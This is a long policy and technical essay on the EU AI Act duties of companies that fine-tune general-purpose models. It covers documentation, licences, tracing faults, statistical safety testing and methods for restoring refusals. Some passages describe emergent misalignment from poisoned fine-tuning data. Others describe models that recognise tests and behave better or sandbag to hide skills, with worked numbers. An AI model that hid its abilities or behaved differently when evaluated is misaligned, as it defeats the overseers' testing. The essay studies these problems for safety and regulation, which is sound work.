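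| Information for product builders | Companies that build the model into AI systems | Changes to the model's capabilities and limitations | Yes |
| Copyright policy | The Act does not require publication | Data used for the modification | No |
| Summary of training content | The public | Data used for the modification | No |

According to the law firm Freshfields, the information for product builders must include a general description of the model and its development, though the provider may protect trade secrets. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models includes a Model Documentation Form, which a provider can use for the first two documents. The form has a field for naming the model that a modifier started from. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, who keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the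 market.

The copyright policy must explain how the modifier will respect copyright owners who have opted out of text and data mining. For example, a company that continues pre-training a model on legal journals must check whether the publishers have reserved their rights. It does not have to investigate the trillions of words that the original developer used. The public summary also covers only the data used for the modification, and it follows a template from the AI Office.

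A summary of training content could also reveal a safety problem if, for example, the modifier had used a collection of malicious software. It is less likely to reveal a small amount of bad data in an otherwise harmless collection. A modifier might honestly use only the word "recipes" to summarize the poisoned fish recipes that made GPT-4o give misaligned answers.

### Recital 109 and its limits

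A recital explains the purpose of an EU law and guides its interpretation, but it does not create duties by itself. Hacker and Holweg describe two ways to read this recital. It could limit the duties of original developers who update their own models, or it could also apply to others who modify them. They prefer the second reading, partly because an original developer often doesn't know that someone has fine-tuned its model. Under the first reading, a company could train a powerful model on hate speech and nobody would have to assess the result. The European Commission's guidelines apply the second reading to modifiers who make a large enough change.

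The same recital, as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, calls for simpler ways for small firms to comply. Limiting the documentation to the modification is sensible for firms of any size, since modifiers usually can't describe training they never saw. But they may describe only what they meant to change. For example, a travel company that fine-tunes a model on booking messages might add a paragraph about the messages to the developer's documentation but leave in a refusal rate that is no longer accurate. Outdated safety figures are arguably worse than none, because a company that builds on the model has reason to trust them. "Information on the modification" should therefore include its effects on the whole model, intended or not.

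The law firm CMS notes in *General-purpose AI models* that modest fine-tuning below the compute threshold brings none of these duties. So even the travel company's paragraph about the booking messages is voluntary.

### The open-source exemption

To qualify for the exemption, a modifier must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Models with systemic risk do not qualify. The European Commission rules out licences that forbid commercial use or require a new agreement once a product has more than a set number of users, but it accepts proportionate restrictions on seriously dangerous uses. A modifier loses the exemption by charging for access or by offering the model only on a website with paid advertisements.

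A modifier can also fail to qualify because of the original developer's licence. If that licence caps the number of users and binds anyone who shares a derivative, the cap still applies even if the modifier gives the modified model away.

The argument for the exemption is that open release supports research and is already transparent. But a product builder can't tell by inspecting the weights whether a modified model has stopped refusing harmful requests. The weights also don't show what data the modifier used, which is why the copyright policy and the public summary remain compulsory. It would be better to exempt open modifiers from the long technical file but require a short statement of what they changed and how the modified model behaves.

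### A specimen record

A useful record of an ordinary fine-tune can fit on one page. The company, models and figures in this one are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | TravelDesk-8B, version 1.1, November 2026 |
| Modifier | Example Travel Ltd, with a named contact for safety problems |
| Base model | ExampleChat-8B, version 2.0, downloaded from the developer's page |
| Earlier modifications | None known |
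| Method | LoRA with *r* = 8, merged into the weights |
| Data | 5,000 booking-support exchanges from company records, about 2 million tokens; names and contact details removed |
| Training compute | About 2.9×10^17 FLOP, for three passes through the data |
| Intended use | Answering customers' questions about their bookings |
| Measured changes | Correct answers about bookings up from 71% to 88%; refusals of 500 harmful prompts down from 90% to 80% |
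| Safeguards | Output filter on the company's own website; the filter does not come with the weights |
| Known gaps | No safety tests in languages other than English |
| Recipients | Two partner companies, named in the company's files |
| Licence | Same terms as the base model |

The company already knows most of the information in the record. Only the refusal rates require extra work, and they are probably the most valuable entry. A partner that sees them can add its own output filter before offering the model to customers. The record would be much less useful without the base model's version number, because a developer may fix a fault in one version and leave it in another. The compute figure matters least to the partner, although EU duties depend on it.

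### Tracing a fault

Records can also help after something goes wrong. Under the EU's General Food Law, a business has to know who supplied a product and which businesses it passed it on to. If an ingredient turns out to contain an undeclared allergen, regulators can trace it back to its source and forward to the products that contain it. Williams and colleagues suggest that modifiers could similarly have to record which model they started from and how they changed it.

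Food law requires both the buyer and the seller to keep records of each sale, which makes products much easier to trace. Suppose each business records a sale 90% of the time, independently of the others. If only buyers keep records, investigators can trace a product back through three sales in 0.9^3, or 73%, of cases. If sellers keep records too, both records of a sale are missing only 1% of the time, and investigators can trace the product in 0.99^3, or 97%, of cases.

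Modifiers of open-weight models can usually trace only backward, because they know which model they downloaded but may not know who downloads theirs. Food regulators can have a product taken off the shelves, but nobody can recall every copy of a set of weights. Tracing is therefore most useful for reaching businesses that would want to fix the problem. If 40 companies use derivatives of a faulty model and their products together cause two harmful incidents a week, finding all the companies in one week instead of eight could prevent 14 incidents, provided they respond at once.

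### How much harm records would prevent

The yardstick used earlier for testing also works for documentation. Now *d* is the share of cases in which the record reveals the danger, and *f* is the share in which a reader then does something about it. In the invented example, 150 of the year's 200 risky modifications are accidental and 60% of those modifiers comply. Suppose that 20% of their records reveal the danger, since most of them have not tested for it, and that readers act on half of the warnings. Documentation then prevents

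150 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 9

of the accidental cases. If every record included a safety test that detected 70% of the problems, the number would rise to about 31. Most of that gain comes from the test, but without the record a company that received the model would not see the result.

For the 50 malicious modifications, at 5% compliance, the same calculation gives a quarter of one case. Even that estimate is too high, because someone who wants a dangerous model has no reason to write an honest warning about it. Williams and colleagues similarly think that up-to-date information along the chain may reduce accidental harm, but that preventing catastrophic misuse may require extensive testing of some models.

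Preventing nine cases is a small benefit, but keeping the records would also cost little. If each of the roughly 6,000 records cost $50 in staff time, the cost per case prevented would be about $33,000. This estimate excludes any harm avoided through faster tracing.

Registration alone would prevent less. An authority that examined a random 2% of the filings would look at about 120 models, of which only about two would be risky. It would do better by choosing filings that reported weaker safeguards or worrying data, but modifiers could easily falsify those answers. If the register were fully public, anyone could search it for a capable model with weak refusals. The authority could instead publish only the name of the base model and a contact, and share the details of weakened safeguards only with companies that need them.

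### What modifiers write now

Modifiers on Hugging Face usually describe their models in a "model card", a page of text that accompanies the files. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* compared cards across families of original and derived models. Derived models tended to have shorter cards, with more text from templates and automatic generators.

A short model card may be adequate, since a modifier may need to describe only the change. Automatically generated text is more worrying because training software can fill in the dataset's name and the number of training steps, but not the reason for choosing the data. It also can't report whether the model still refuses dangerous requests unless someone has tested that. A legal duty to publish a card could easily produce thousands more cards with these gaps.

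The study also found that licences drift from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive terms or "copyleft" terms, which require anyone who shares a derivative to use the same licence terms. A modifier generally can't grant rights that the original developer has withheld, so some of the licence labels are probably wrong. A company that trusts a wrong label may never learn of the original developer's rules on acceptable use.

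*Economies of Open Intelligence* found that models whose licences allow any use have been losing their share of downloads, mainly to models whose licences include an acceptable-use policy. This is compatible with the apparently opposite trend within model families, because it concerns downloads rather than licence changes. Original developers may be attaching more conditions to popular models while modifiers drop conditions from the versions they release.

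The download study also suggests that basic facts about a model can be hard to find. The researchers trained annotators with strong backgrounds in computer science to answer questions about each model, including whether it derived from another model and whether its training data was fully documented. When necessary, the annotators looked for a research paper or a code repository. A small firm choosing a model for its website is unlikely to search that thoroughly.

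Both studies date from 2025 and describe records but not their consequences. No study seems to compare accidents among well-documented and poorly documented models, so the benefit of better records is still an inference from how people would use them.

### Missing facts in both directions

Modifiers can't document what they don't know about the original model, and the AI Act doesn't always entitle them to that information. The Act requires the original developer to inform companies that intend to build the model into an AI system. Someone who fine-tunes a model and reposts it, without making a product, does not clearly qualify. The models that outsiders can modify most freely are those that meet the Act's open-source conditions, and their developers don't have to supply this information to anyone unless the model has systemic risk.

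American food law requires a company that sells an approved additive to give directions that keep food producers within the additive's safe limits. Model developers could likewise state how much and what kinds of fine-tuning their safety margin covers. Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance of this kind, with clear version numbers and suggested tests for modified models.

Original developers have no general statutory right to learn about modifications to their models. Hacker and Holweg point out that a developer often will not, and "must not", know about a customer's fine-tuning. A hospital, for example, may have good reasons to keep its training data private. But a developer that doesn't know who has modified its model can't warn them when it discovers a fault.

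Contracts can fill part of this gap. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick recommends contractual approaches for providers and licensees. The operator of a fine-tuning service can require customers to report certain changes and close the accounts of those who don't. But a developer that releases a model's weights openly may not know who has modified it.

A developer could also lose its exemption by including a reporting clause in an open-weight licence. The European Commission allows licences to require credit for the original authors and the same terms for derivatives, but it is unclear whether it would accept a duty to report modifications. If it did not, a developer that included one would have to prepare the two documents it could otherwise skip. The Commission could remove that deterrent by confirming that an open-source licence may require modifiers to name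 the base model and report serious faults.

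## Testing the modified model

A modifier must measure a fall in refusals before documenting it. A testing duty would require modifiers to take that measurement before release and act on the result. EU law already imposes this duty on providers of models with systemic risk, who include very few modifiers, but for everyone else it is a proposal.

### From choosing risks to releasing the model

The modifier starts by listing the harms that matter for this model. A travel company might list bad advice to customers, leaks of their personal details and answers to harmful requests that the model used to refuse, while a security firm that has trained a model on software flaws would add hacking. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies that follow it to always consider four risks if their models have systemic risk: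 weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

Next, the modifier picks the tests and decides what result would stop the release. The modifier should do this before seeing any scores, because afterwards it is very tempting to set the limit just above whatever the model got. The modifier then runs the same tests on the base model and the modified model, with the same prompts, temperature and method of sorting the answers. Copying the base model's scores from the developer's website takes less work but is risky, because the developer may have used different settings, which alone could explain a difference in scores.

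Hacker and Holweg propose dividing the testing. The original developer would test the base model on standard benchmarks and publish the results. The modifier would repeat those tests on the modified model, then add others suited to that model's intended use. The extra tests are necessary because general benchmarks can easily miss faults that come from the modifier's own data. In one of their scenarios, a model falsely accuses a law professor of a crime because its fine-tuning data included news reports of similar accusations at the same organisation. In another, a chatbot gives suicidal advice because the modifier left psychological warning signs out of its training.

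If the modified model does worse, the modifier should read the failed answers, because the sorting software may have misjudged some of them. Retraining with a different random seed shows whether the problem recurs, and retraining without a suspect part of the data may reveal the cause.

After testing, the modifier releases the model, repairs it or drops it. A repair is another modification, so the tests have to start again. Under the EU code, a company may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict the model, withdraw it or keep it off the market. Withdrawal does little once people have downloaded the weights, so tests of an open-weight model are useful mainly before release.

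### Failure mode and effects analysis

No firm can test for everything, and Hacker and Holweg suggest setting priorities with failure mode and effects analysis. Engineers using this method list the ways a product or process could fail and rate each one for severity, likelihood and how hard it would be to detect. In a common version, each rating runs from 1 to 10 and they multiply the three.

Here is an invented example for a clinic that fine-tunes a model to answer patients' questions. A high detection rating means the clinic would probably miss the failure.

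| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Detection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives overdose details to someone in crisis | 10 | 3 | 6 | 180 |
| Gives a wrong dose from an old leaflet | 8 | 4 | 5 | 160 |
| Reveals another patient's details | 7 | 2 | 8 | 112 |
| Refuses an ordinary health question | 3 | 7 | 2 | 42 |
| Helps someone prepare a poison | 10 | 1 | 4 | 40 |

The clinic would start with overdoses. If it wrote a good set of test conversations about them, the detection rating might fall from 6 to 2 and the score from 180 to 60. However, the model would be no safer until the clinic fixed any problems the conversations revealed.

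Multiplying the ratings is flawed because a low likelihood can offset a terrible outcome. In the bottom two rows, needless refusals score slightly higher than help with poisoning. A sensible rule would be to investigate every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its total. The ratings are also guesses, and a clinic that doesn't know fine-tuning can weaken refusals may give the first row a likelihood of 1.

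### Changes that an average can hide

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to measure how much a model's behaviour has changed. A modifier could use them to decide where to look for problems.

One is to estimate each model's level in several broad abilities and add up the differences. If *o*ᵢ is the original's level in ability *i* and *m*ᵢ the modified model's, the distance is

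*d* = Σ |*o*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ|

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single difference because the sums for successive changes in the same direction can be added together. For safety, the largest difference seems more useful. A model that gains one level in one ability has the same sum as a model that gains a quarter of a level in each of four, but the larger gain in one ability is more likely to matter if that ability is dangerous. The sum also counts a loss of skill the same as a gain.

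The other measure compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It is called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probability agreement, and its formula is

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp)/(1 − *c*_exp)

where *c*_obs is how often the models agree and *c*_exp is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

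In the earlier example, two models each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, with 600 of those in common. If each question has four options and the models choose the same wrong answer on 140 of the 200 questions both get wrong, they agree on 740 questions, so *c*_obs is 0.74. Unrelated models would agree at a rate of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3, or 0.52. This gives κ = 0.22/0.48, or about 0.46, which is well below 1 even though the models' scores are identical. The modifier would still have to read the changed answers to find out whether any were dangerous.

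### How much a test result proves

Suppose a modifier puts 400 harmful prompts to both models. The base model gives 4 harmful answers (1%) and the modified model gives 16 (4%), a rise of 3 percentage points. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the standard error is

√(0.01 × 0.99/400 + 0.04 × 0.96/400) ≈ 0.011

and the 95% interval runs from about 0.85 to 5.15 points. Since it excludes zero, chance variation among the prompts is an unlikely explanation. But the true rise could be less than one point or more than five.

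Because both models answered the same prompts, the modifier may be able to narrow the interval a little by comparing them prompt by prompt. If the base model's four failures are all among the modified model's sixteen, the models differ on only 12 prompts, and the interval is about 1.3 to 4.7 points. If none of the failures overlap, it is about 0.8 to 5.2 points. All these intervals are approximate because four failures is a small number.

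Suppose the modified model answers 300 independent prompts without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the result rules out a rate above about 1% at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts approximates this upper limit, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

A model can give 300 clean answers and still have a failure rate above zero. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 74% chance of passing this test, and it would give about 100 harmful answers to 100,000 similar requests. The trials must also be independent. If the modifier wrote ten versions of each of 30 questions, and the model always treats the ten versions alike, the test counts as only 30 trials and rules out only failure rates above about 10%.

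Neither result shows whether the harmful answers would help anyone do harm, how the model would respond to prompts unlike those in the test, or what someone could get from the model by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, someone who tries 200 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The rise from 4 failures to 16 comes from a single training run, so another run on the same data might produce a smaller rise or none.

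### Known problems, unknown problems and test recognition

A small test can detect the most common accident. Even with 100 prompts for each model, the Llama-based clinical assistant's drop in refusals would be about five standard errors, so a modifier who looked for it would almost certainly find it.

The same test would probably have missed the emergent misalignment in the GPT-4o models trained on insecure code. Adding the standard questions for emergent misalignment would have caught it, but would have missed the narrower fault in the models trained on poisoned fish recipes. The detection rate *d* in the earlier yardstick can therefore be close to 1 for a known problem and close to 0 for one nobody thought to test for.

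More tests help, but they also produce more false alarms. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an unchanged model, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A modifier should repeat any test that gives a worrying result, using fresh prompts, before spending money on a repair.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, or hide a skill, which researchers call sandbagging. Samwald and colleagues list the ability to detect evaluation as a possible source of systemic risk, and signatories to the EU code must use techniques that minimise deception during tests.

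Suppose, for example, that a model recognises 90% of test prompts as tests and never fails on those, but fails on 5% of the rest. Its failure rate in the test is 0.5%, a tenth of the 5% rate in real use. It has about a 22% chance of getting through 300 test prompts without a failure, and the modifier would then wrongly conclude that the real rate was below 1%.

Testing the base model as well doesn't correct for models behaving better when they recognise a test. If both models recognise the test 90% of the time and never fail when they do, a modification that raises the real failure rate from 1% to 5% will appear to raise it from 0.1% to 0.5%. With 400 prompts, the expected number of failures would rise from 0.4 to 2.

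The obvious remedy is to make the test look like ordinary use. A travel company could rewrite real customer messages, with personal details removed, and run them through its website's software. The EU code also requires tests to match the tools and scaffolding people are likely to use with the model. Evaluators should also have access, where appropriate, to the model's internal activity and written reasoning, since either may show that it has detected the test. Someone with the weights can examine both, but a customer of a fine-tuning service often can't.

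### Three standards of proof

A regulator also has to decide what the tests must show. A modifier could show that the risk has not materially changed, that the original developer's safety case still covers the modified model, or that a new safety case supports its release. Williams and colleagues would accept evidence that the original safety case still holds or that the modifier has dealt with the added risk, for instance by confining the model to a restricted environment.

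To see how these standards differ, suppose a developer's safety case covers any model that scores below 60 on a test of dangerous skill, and its own model scores 45. A modified version that scores 46 has probably not changed materially. One that scores 55 has changed materially, but the developer's safety case still covers it. One that scores 63 needs a new safety case, perhaps one that allows only a few vetted customers to use the model.

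**No material change** is the easiest standard to meet because the modifier only has to compare the modified model with the original. But a small test can miss a real change. If both models refuse 90% of 50 prompts, the 95% interval for the difference is about 12 points either way. With 5,000 prompts, it is about 1.2 points. Because a modifier could otherwise pass by running too small a test, it should have to show that any fall in refusals is smaller than a set margin, such as five points.

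This standard also doesn't test whether the base model was safe, so a modifier who starts from a model with poor safeguards can pass by making it no worse. Small changes can also add up. If ten modifiers in turn each raise a model's score on a test of dangerous skills by two points, and each compares their model only with the one they received, the final model scores 20 points above the original. Every modifier in the chain should have to compare their model with the most recent one that someone fully assessed.

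**Staying within the developer's safety case** avoids some of this, but the modifier has to know why the developer thought the model was safe. For example, weakening the model's refusals doesn't affect an argument that the model couldn't give much dangerous help even without them, but it invalidates an argument that depended on them, even if the model scores the same on capability tests.

Developers who follow the EU code must already list the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. Modifiers need this information, but it goes into a confidential report to the AI Office. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Publishing the conditions, with any dangerous details removed, would make this standard much more practical.

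Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for bounding changes in behaviour that would let developers promise in advance that, say, fine-tuning on fewer than 10,000 examples is safe. They doubt that one will appear soon. A developer can estimate a margin from its own fine-tuning experiments, but the modifier still has to test the modified model. Each modification also uses up some of the margin, so whoever next modifies the version that scored 55 has only five points left instead of fifteen.

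**A new safety case** is the most demanding standard. It makes sense for a security firm that has greatly improved a capable model's hacking skills, but it would be wildly excessive for most booking assistants.

### The EU code's shortcut for similar models

The EU code offers a version of the "no material change" standard. A company can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model", and it makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk. To serve as the reference, a model must meet three conditions set out by Samwald and colleagues:

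- It was on the market before the safety chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its report.
- The company knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for the company's own models. For someone else's, the assumption applies only if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
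- There is no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

- After identifying the risks, the company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- Its scores on relevant, up-to-date lightweight benchmarks are all no higher than the reference model's, give or take a negligible error. The company may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
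- The company knows of no difference, including in safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other good reason to think the risk has risen.

The company has to leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information, and explain in its report to the AI Office how the model qualifies. In return, it can skip the independent outside evaluation for that risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

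These conditions deal fairly well with models whose refusals have been removed. Removing refusals may leave every capability score unchanged, so such a model could pass on benchmarks, but it would fail the last condition because its safeguards are different. A bank that accidentally weakened its model's refusals wouldn't know of the difference, so it could arguably still qualify, unless it had tested for the problem or had other good reason to suspect it.

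The exemption for models from before July 2025 is harder to defend because nobody need have assessed them. It does less damage as those models fall further behind newer ones, because a modified version that was much more capable than its old base would fail the benchmark comparison. The conditions also do not expressly prevent a company from using a model that took the shortcut as the next reference, so a series of small increases in capability could escape a full assessment.

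Modifiers would often struggle to use the shortcut. Those who download a model's weights don't get everything the developer knew about it, and customers of a closed fine-tuning service don't even get the weights. Cursor would have had a further problem with Composer 2, a rare modification above the EU's compute threshold. To make it, Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 to be better at coding, which probably raised the model's scores on tests relevant to hacking.

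The rules are more likely to help companies that update their own models. If a company deliberately changes its model in a way that materially undermines the model's earlier safety justification, it must finish a new assessment before putting the changed version on the market. It can reuse any parts of the old assessment that still apply.

### Medicines and aircraft

Williams and colleagues compare modified models with three examples from industries that have long experience with changes to approved products. One is generic drugs. A company that wants to sell a generic must show that the drug is equivalent to the brand-name original. In the United States, it must show that the two have the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength. Similarly, a modifier might have to show that a modified model does as well as the original on safety tests.

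This comparison is flawed because a generic drug is supposed to be the same as the original, whereas people modify a model to make it different. Regulators can also learn a lot about a generic from a few measurements, such as how much of the drug reaches the blood. A general-purpose model has no equivalent measurement, because it can do thousands of things and a change may affect only one of them. Unlike a drug, a model can also behave differently when a user words a request cleverly.

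The EU and UK rules on "variations", which require prior approval only for major changes to a licensed medicine, are a closer comparison because they cover deliberate changes. But these rules work because manufacturers and regulators can usually tell in advance which changes are major, which is much harder with models. A manufacturer also knows well how its own medicine is made, while someone modifying a model may know little about how the developer made the original.

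The closest match is in aviation, where anyone who wants to modify a certified aircraft, including an outside company, needs a supplemental type certificate. A firm that adds winglets to save fuel must show that the winglets are sound and that the whole aircraft is still safe with them. Minor changes, which don't appreciably affect things like weight, balance or strength, face lighter requirements, and a very extensive redesign may need a new type certificate.

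Testing the whole modified model, not only the skill the modifier wanted to improve, follows the same principle as testing a modified aircraft. But engineers can calculate much of a winglet's effect on the wing before the plane flies, while nobody can yet calculate how training on 5,000 booking messages will change which requests a model refuses. Every modified aircraft also starts from a certified design, whereas most base models have never needed approval. If a modification proves dangerous, regulators can ground the planes, but they have no comparable way to stop people from using model weights they have already downloaded.

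### Who could test for dangerous capabilities

Small firms can afford to check whether a modified model still refuses the requests that the original refused. Putting 500 prompts to both models produces 1,000 answers. If each answer is 300 tokens long and a rented chip generates 100 tokens a second, the job takes 50 minutes and costs about $2 at the chip price assumed earlier. Someone still has to choose the prompts and read a sample of the answers, which might take a day.

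Hacker and Holweg would let modifiers release minor modifications without testing them first, provided they do a consequence scan and document the change. They would also let small firms rely mainly on scans, codes of conduct and templates. This seems too lenient for fine-tuning, because a scan can easily miss that a model has stopped refusing harmful requests, and testing for this costs little.

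Tests for dangerous capabilities can be expensive and require specialists. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. If three specialists cost $800 a day each, 20 days of their work costs $48,000 for one risk and $192,000 for all four, before computing. The materials can also be expensive, like the $200,000 collection of biological-threat text mentioned earlier. The EU code's suggested qualifications for evaluators include a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field, and few start-ups that fine-tune chatbots employ such people.

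Most organizations that modify a general-purpose AI model don't need to test the modified version themselves. If a developer has shown that its small model can't help much with biological weapons even after determined fine-tuning, a travel company that trains it on booking messages can reasonably rely on that result. A firm that has trained a capable model on virology papers or software flaws can't rely on the developer's earlier results, and it needs help from somebody with the right tests.

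A developer that runs a fine-tuning service is well placed to test the models its customers modify. Suppose a test costs $200,000 to build and $500 to run on each model. If 100 customers split the cost of building it, each pays $2,500 to have one model tested. The developer also already has the modified weights, so they don't have to be transferred. But the developer may compete with the customer, so the customer should be able to take a disputed result to an outside evaluator.

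A model host could do the basic screening for open-weight models. At $2 each, testing the most downloaded 1.5% of models on Hugging Face, or roughly 48,000, would cost less than $100,000 in computing, though larger models would cost more to test. The host could keep its test prompts secret. However, screening by popularity would miss dangerous models with few downloads.

Tests involving weapons probably belong with government institutes or specialist evaluators, because the questions and correct answers can themselves be dangerous. The EU code allows small companies to ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation, but it says only that the office "may provide support or resources". METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a free safety policy template based mainly on the EU code. The template could save a small firm some drafting, but the firm would still need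 to have its model tested.

There may be too few qualified evaluators to meet demand. Under the EU code, a company that looks early and finds nobody suitable, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days, may go ahead without an outside evaluation. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A similar exception for modifiers would be reasonable if the modified model is probably harmless. If the model has much stronger hacking or biological skills, it would be safer to delay the release until somebody competent could test it.

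## Adding and restoring safeguards

When a test shows that a modification has made a model more dangerous, someone has to repair the model or keep it away from people who could misuse it. The safeguards duty on Williams and colleagues' list would make this the modifier's job. Companies that follow the EU code for models with systemic risk already have to do something similar, but for nearly all other modifiers the duty is only a proposal.

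### Mixing safety examples into the training data

Protecting a model takes the least work during fine-tuning. The modifier adds harmful requests paired with safe answers to the training data, so the model keeps training on refusals while it learns the new task. The original developer's safety examples would be the obvious choice, but developers rarely publish them, even when they publish the weights.

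Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, had each model write substitutes. They prompted it to produce requests on safety topics and then to answer them. Another model flagged the unsafe answers, and the researchers replaced those with safe ones. They then fine-tuned four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on five harmless tasks, such as school mathematics and medical questions, with safety examples making up 10% of the data. For comparison, they did the same with two public safety datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails. These are the average shares of harmful answers after fine-tuning:

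| Model | No safety examples | Aegis | BeaverTails | Model's own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.95% | 2.53% | 14.01% | 0.50% |
| Llama 3 | 6.28% | 3.62% | 31.60% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.41% | 11.78% | 42.21% | 10.70% |
| Mistral | 45.54% | 12.81% | 43.42% | 13.68% |

Adding BeaverTails made three of the four models much worse than adding nothing, which Fang and colleagues attribute to noisy and poorly checked examples. A modifier who used it would still have satisfied a rule that only required "safety data". Adding more data can also increase harmful answers. When Fang and colleagues raised the share of Llama 3's own examples from 10% to 30% during mathematics training, the model's rate of harmful answers on one test rose from 0.86% to 8.07%.

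Most of Llama 3's improvement came from correcting the unsafe answers. With the uncorrected examples, its rate was 5.91%, hardly better than with no examples. A modifier therefore needs a reliable way to find unsafe answers, as well as a model that can write examples.

Usefulness mostly changed by less than a percentage point, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 73.1% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and from 56.9% to 52.7% on medical questions. A clinic that lost four points of medical accuracy might reasonably look for another method. Adding safety examples takes modest labour, since a travel company with 5,000 booking exchanges would need only about 556 to make them 10% of its training data.

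### Penalising changes during training

A modifier can also penalise the model for drifting away from the original. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the error on the new task. With a penalty, it minimises

task error + λ × *K*

where *K* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' word probabilities, averaged over the training data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0 this is ordinary fine-tuning. A large λ keeps the model close to the original, including in the things the modifier wants to change.

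Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested this penalty on Qwen2.5 models that they fine-tuned on subtly harmful advice. They also tried mixing in 5% of ordinary helpful conversations, chosen because deliberately misaligned models predicted the answers badly while the original predicted them well. Another method, LDIFS, penalises changes in the model's internal activity, and earlier researchers had proposed it to stop models forgetting concepts. These are some of the results for the 7-billion-parameter model after training on bad legal advice:

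| Protection during training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to legal questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| Divergence penalty (λ = 0.1) | 2.2% | 8.7% |
| 5% selected conversations | 0.8% | 21.7% |
| LDIFS | 26.8% | 22.0% |

LDIFS had almost no effect. The selected conversations nearly eliminated the general misalignment but left the bad legal advice intact. Kaczér and colleagues count that as a strength, because a customer may have a legitimate reason to train a narrow bad behaviour. For a law firm that has bad data by accident, it is a serious failing, because the firm's model would pass the standard test questions for emergent misalignment and still mislead clients about the law.

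The divergence penalty can stop a model from learning tasks that contradict what it already knows. Kaczér and colleagues tested this by swapping the meanings of arithmetic symbols, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. The model got between 30% and 38% correct on the swapped versions after ordinary fine-tuning, but 0% or 1% with the penalty. On a more realistic task, answering questions about texts in Faroese, the model scored slightly higher with the penalty (44.6%) than without it (41.6%). The penalty consistently raised the Faroese score when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds.

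Setting λ is hard in practice. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, a 2026 paper on the same problem, reports that a uniform penalty fails to preserve safe behaviour when it is too weak. It proposes penalising changes more heavily on the words that matter most for safety and letting the rest adapt to the task. The protection may also be lost when someone next modifies the model. Kaczér and colleagues cite evidence that a little further training without the penalty brings the broad misalignment back.

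### Repairing a finished model

The most direct way to repair safeguards after fine-tuning is to train the model on refusals again, which a modifier can do even if someone else damaged the model. The earlier experiment with alternating harmful and good data gives some reason for optimism, since misaligned answers became less frequent soon after the good data returned. But the extra training can weaken the model's new skill, so the modifier has to repeat the tests of both usefulness and safety.

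SafeLoRA, published in 2024, needs no further training. It subtracts the weights of a developer's raw model from those of the finished chat model and treats the difference as the direction in which safety training moved the weights. It then compares the modifier's LoRA correction with its projection onto that direction. If the two differ too much, it replaces the correction with the projection. The method requires the weights of both the raw and the finished model, so customers of a closed service can't use it.

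In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested SafeLoRA for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. After ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 68.5% and gave harmful answers to 6.9% of unsafe prompts. The most accurate SafeLoRA version more than halved harmful answers, to 3.2%, and scored only slightly lower, at 67.8%. The safest version cut harmful answers to 2.5%, but its mathematics score fell to 49.7%.

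SafeLoRA did not carry over reliably to Qwen. On science questions, ordinary fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 77.7% accuracy and 5.7% harmful answers. Even the safest SafeLoRA version was less accurate (67.8%) and gave more harmful answers (6.6%). This may be because limiting changes to the weights doesn't by itself prevent the shifts in internal activity that weaken safety, as *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues.

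Some apparent repairs may also be measurement errors. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and it began answering harmful requests with single letters too. Llama Guard, the model they used as a judge, classified many of those letters as unsafe. The recorded harm rate was 48.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.5% with SafeLoRA, but some of that drop may have occurred only because the SafeLoRA model had gone back to writing sentences.

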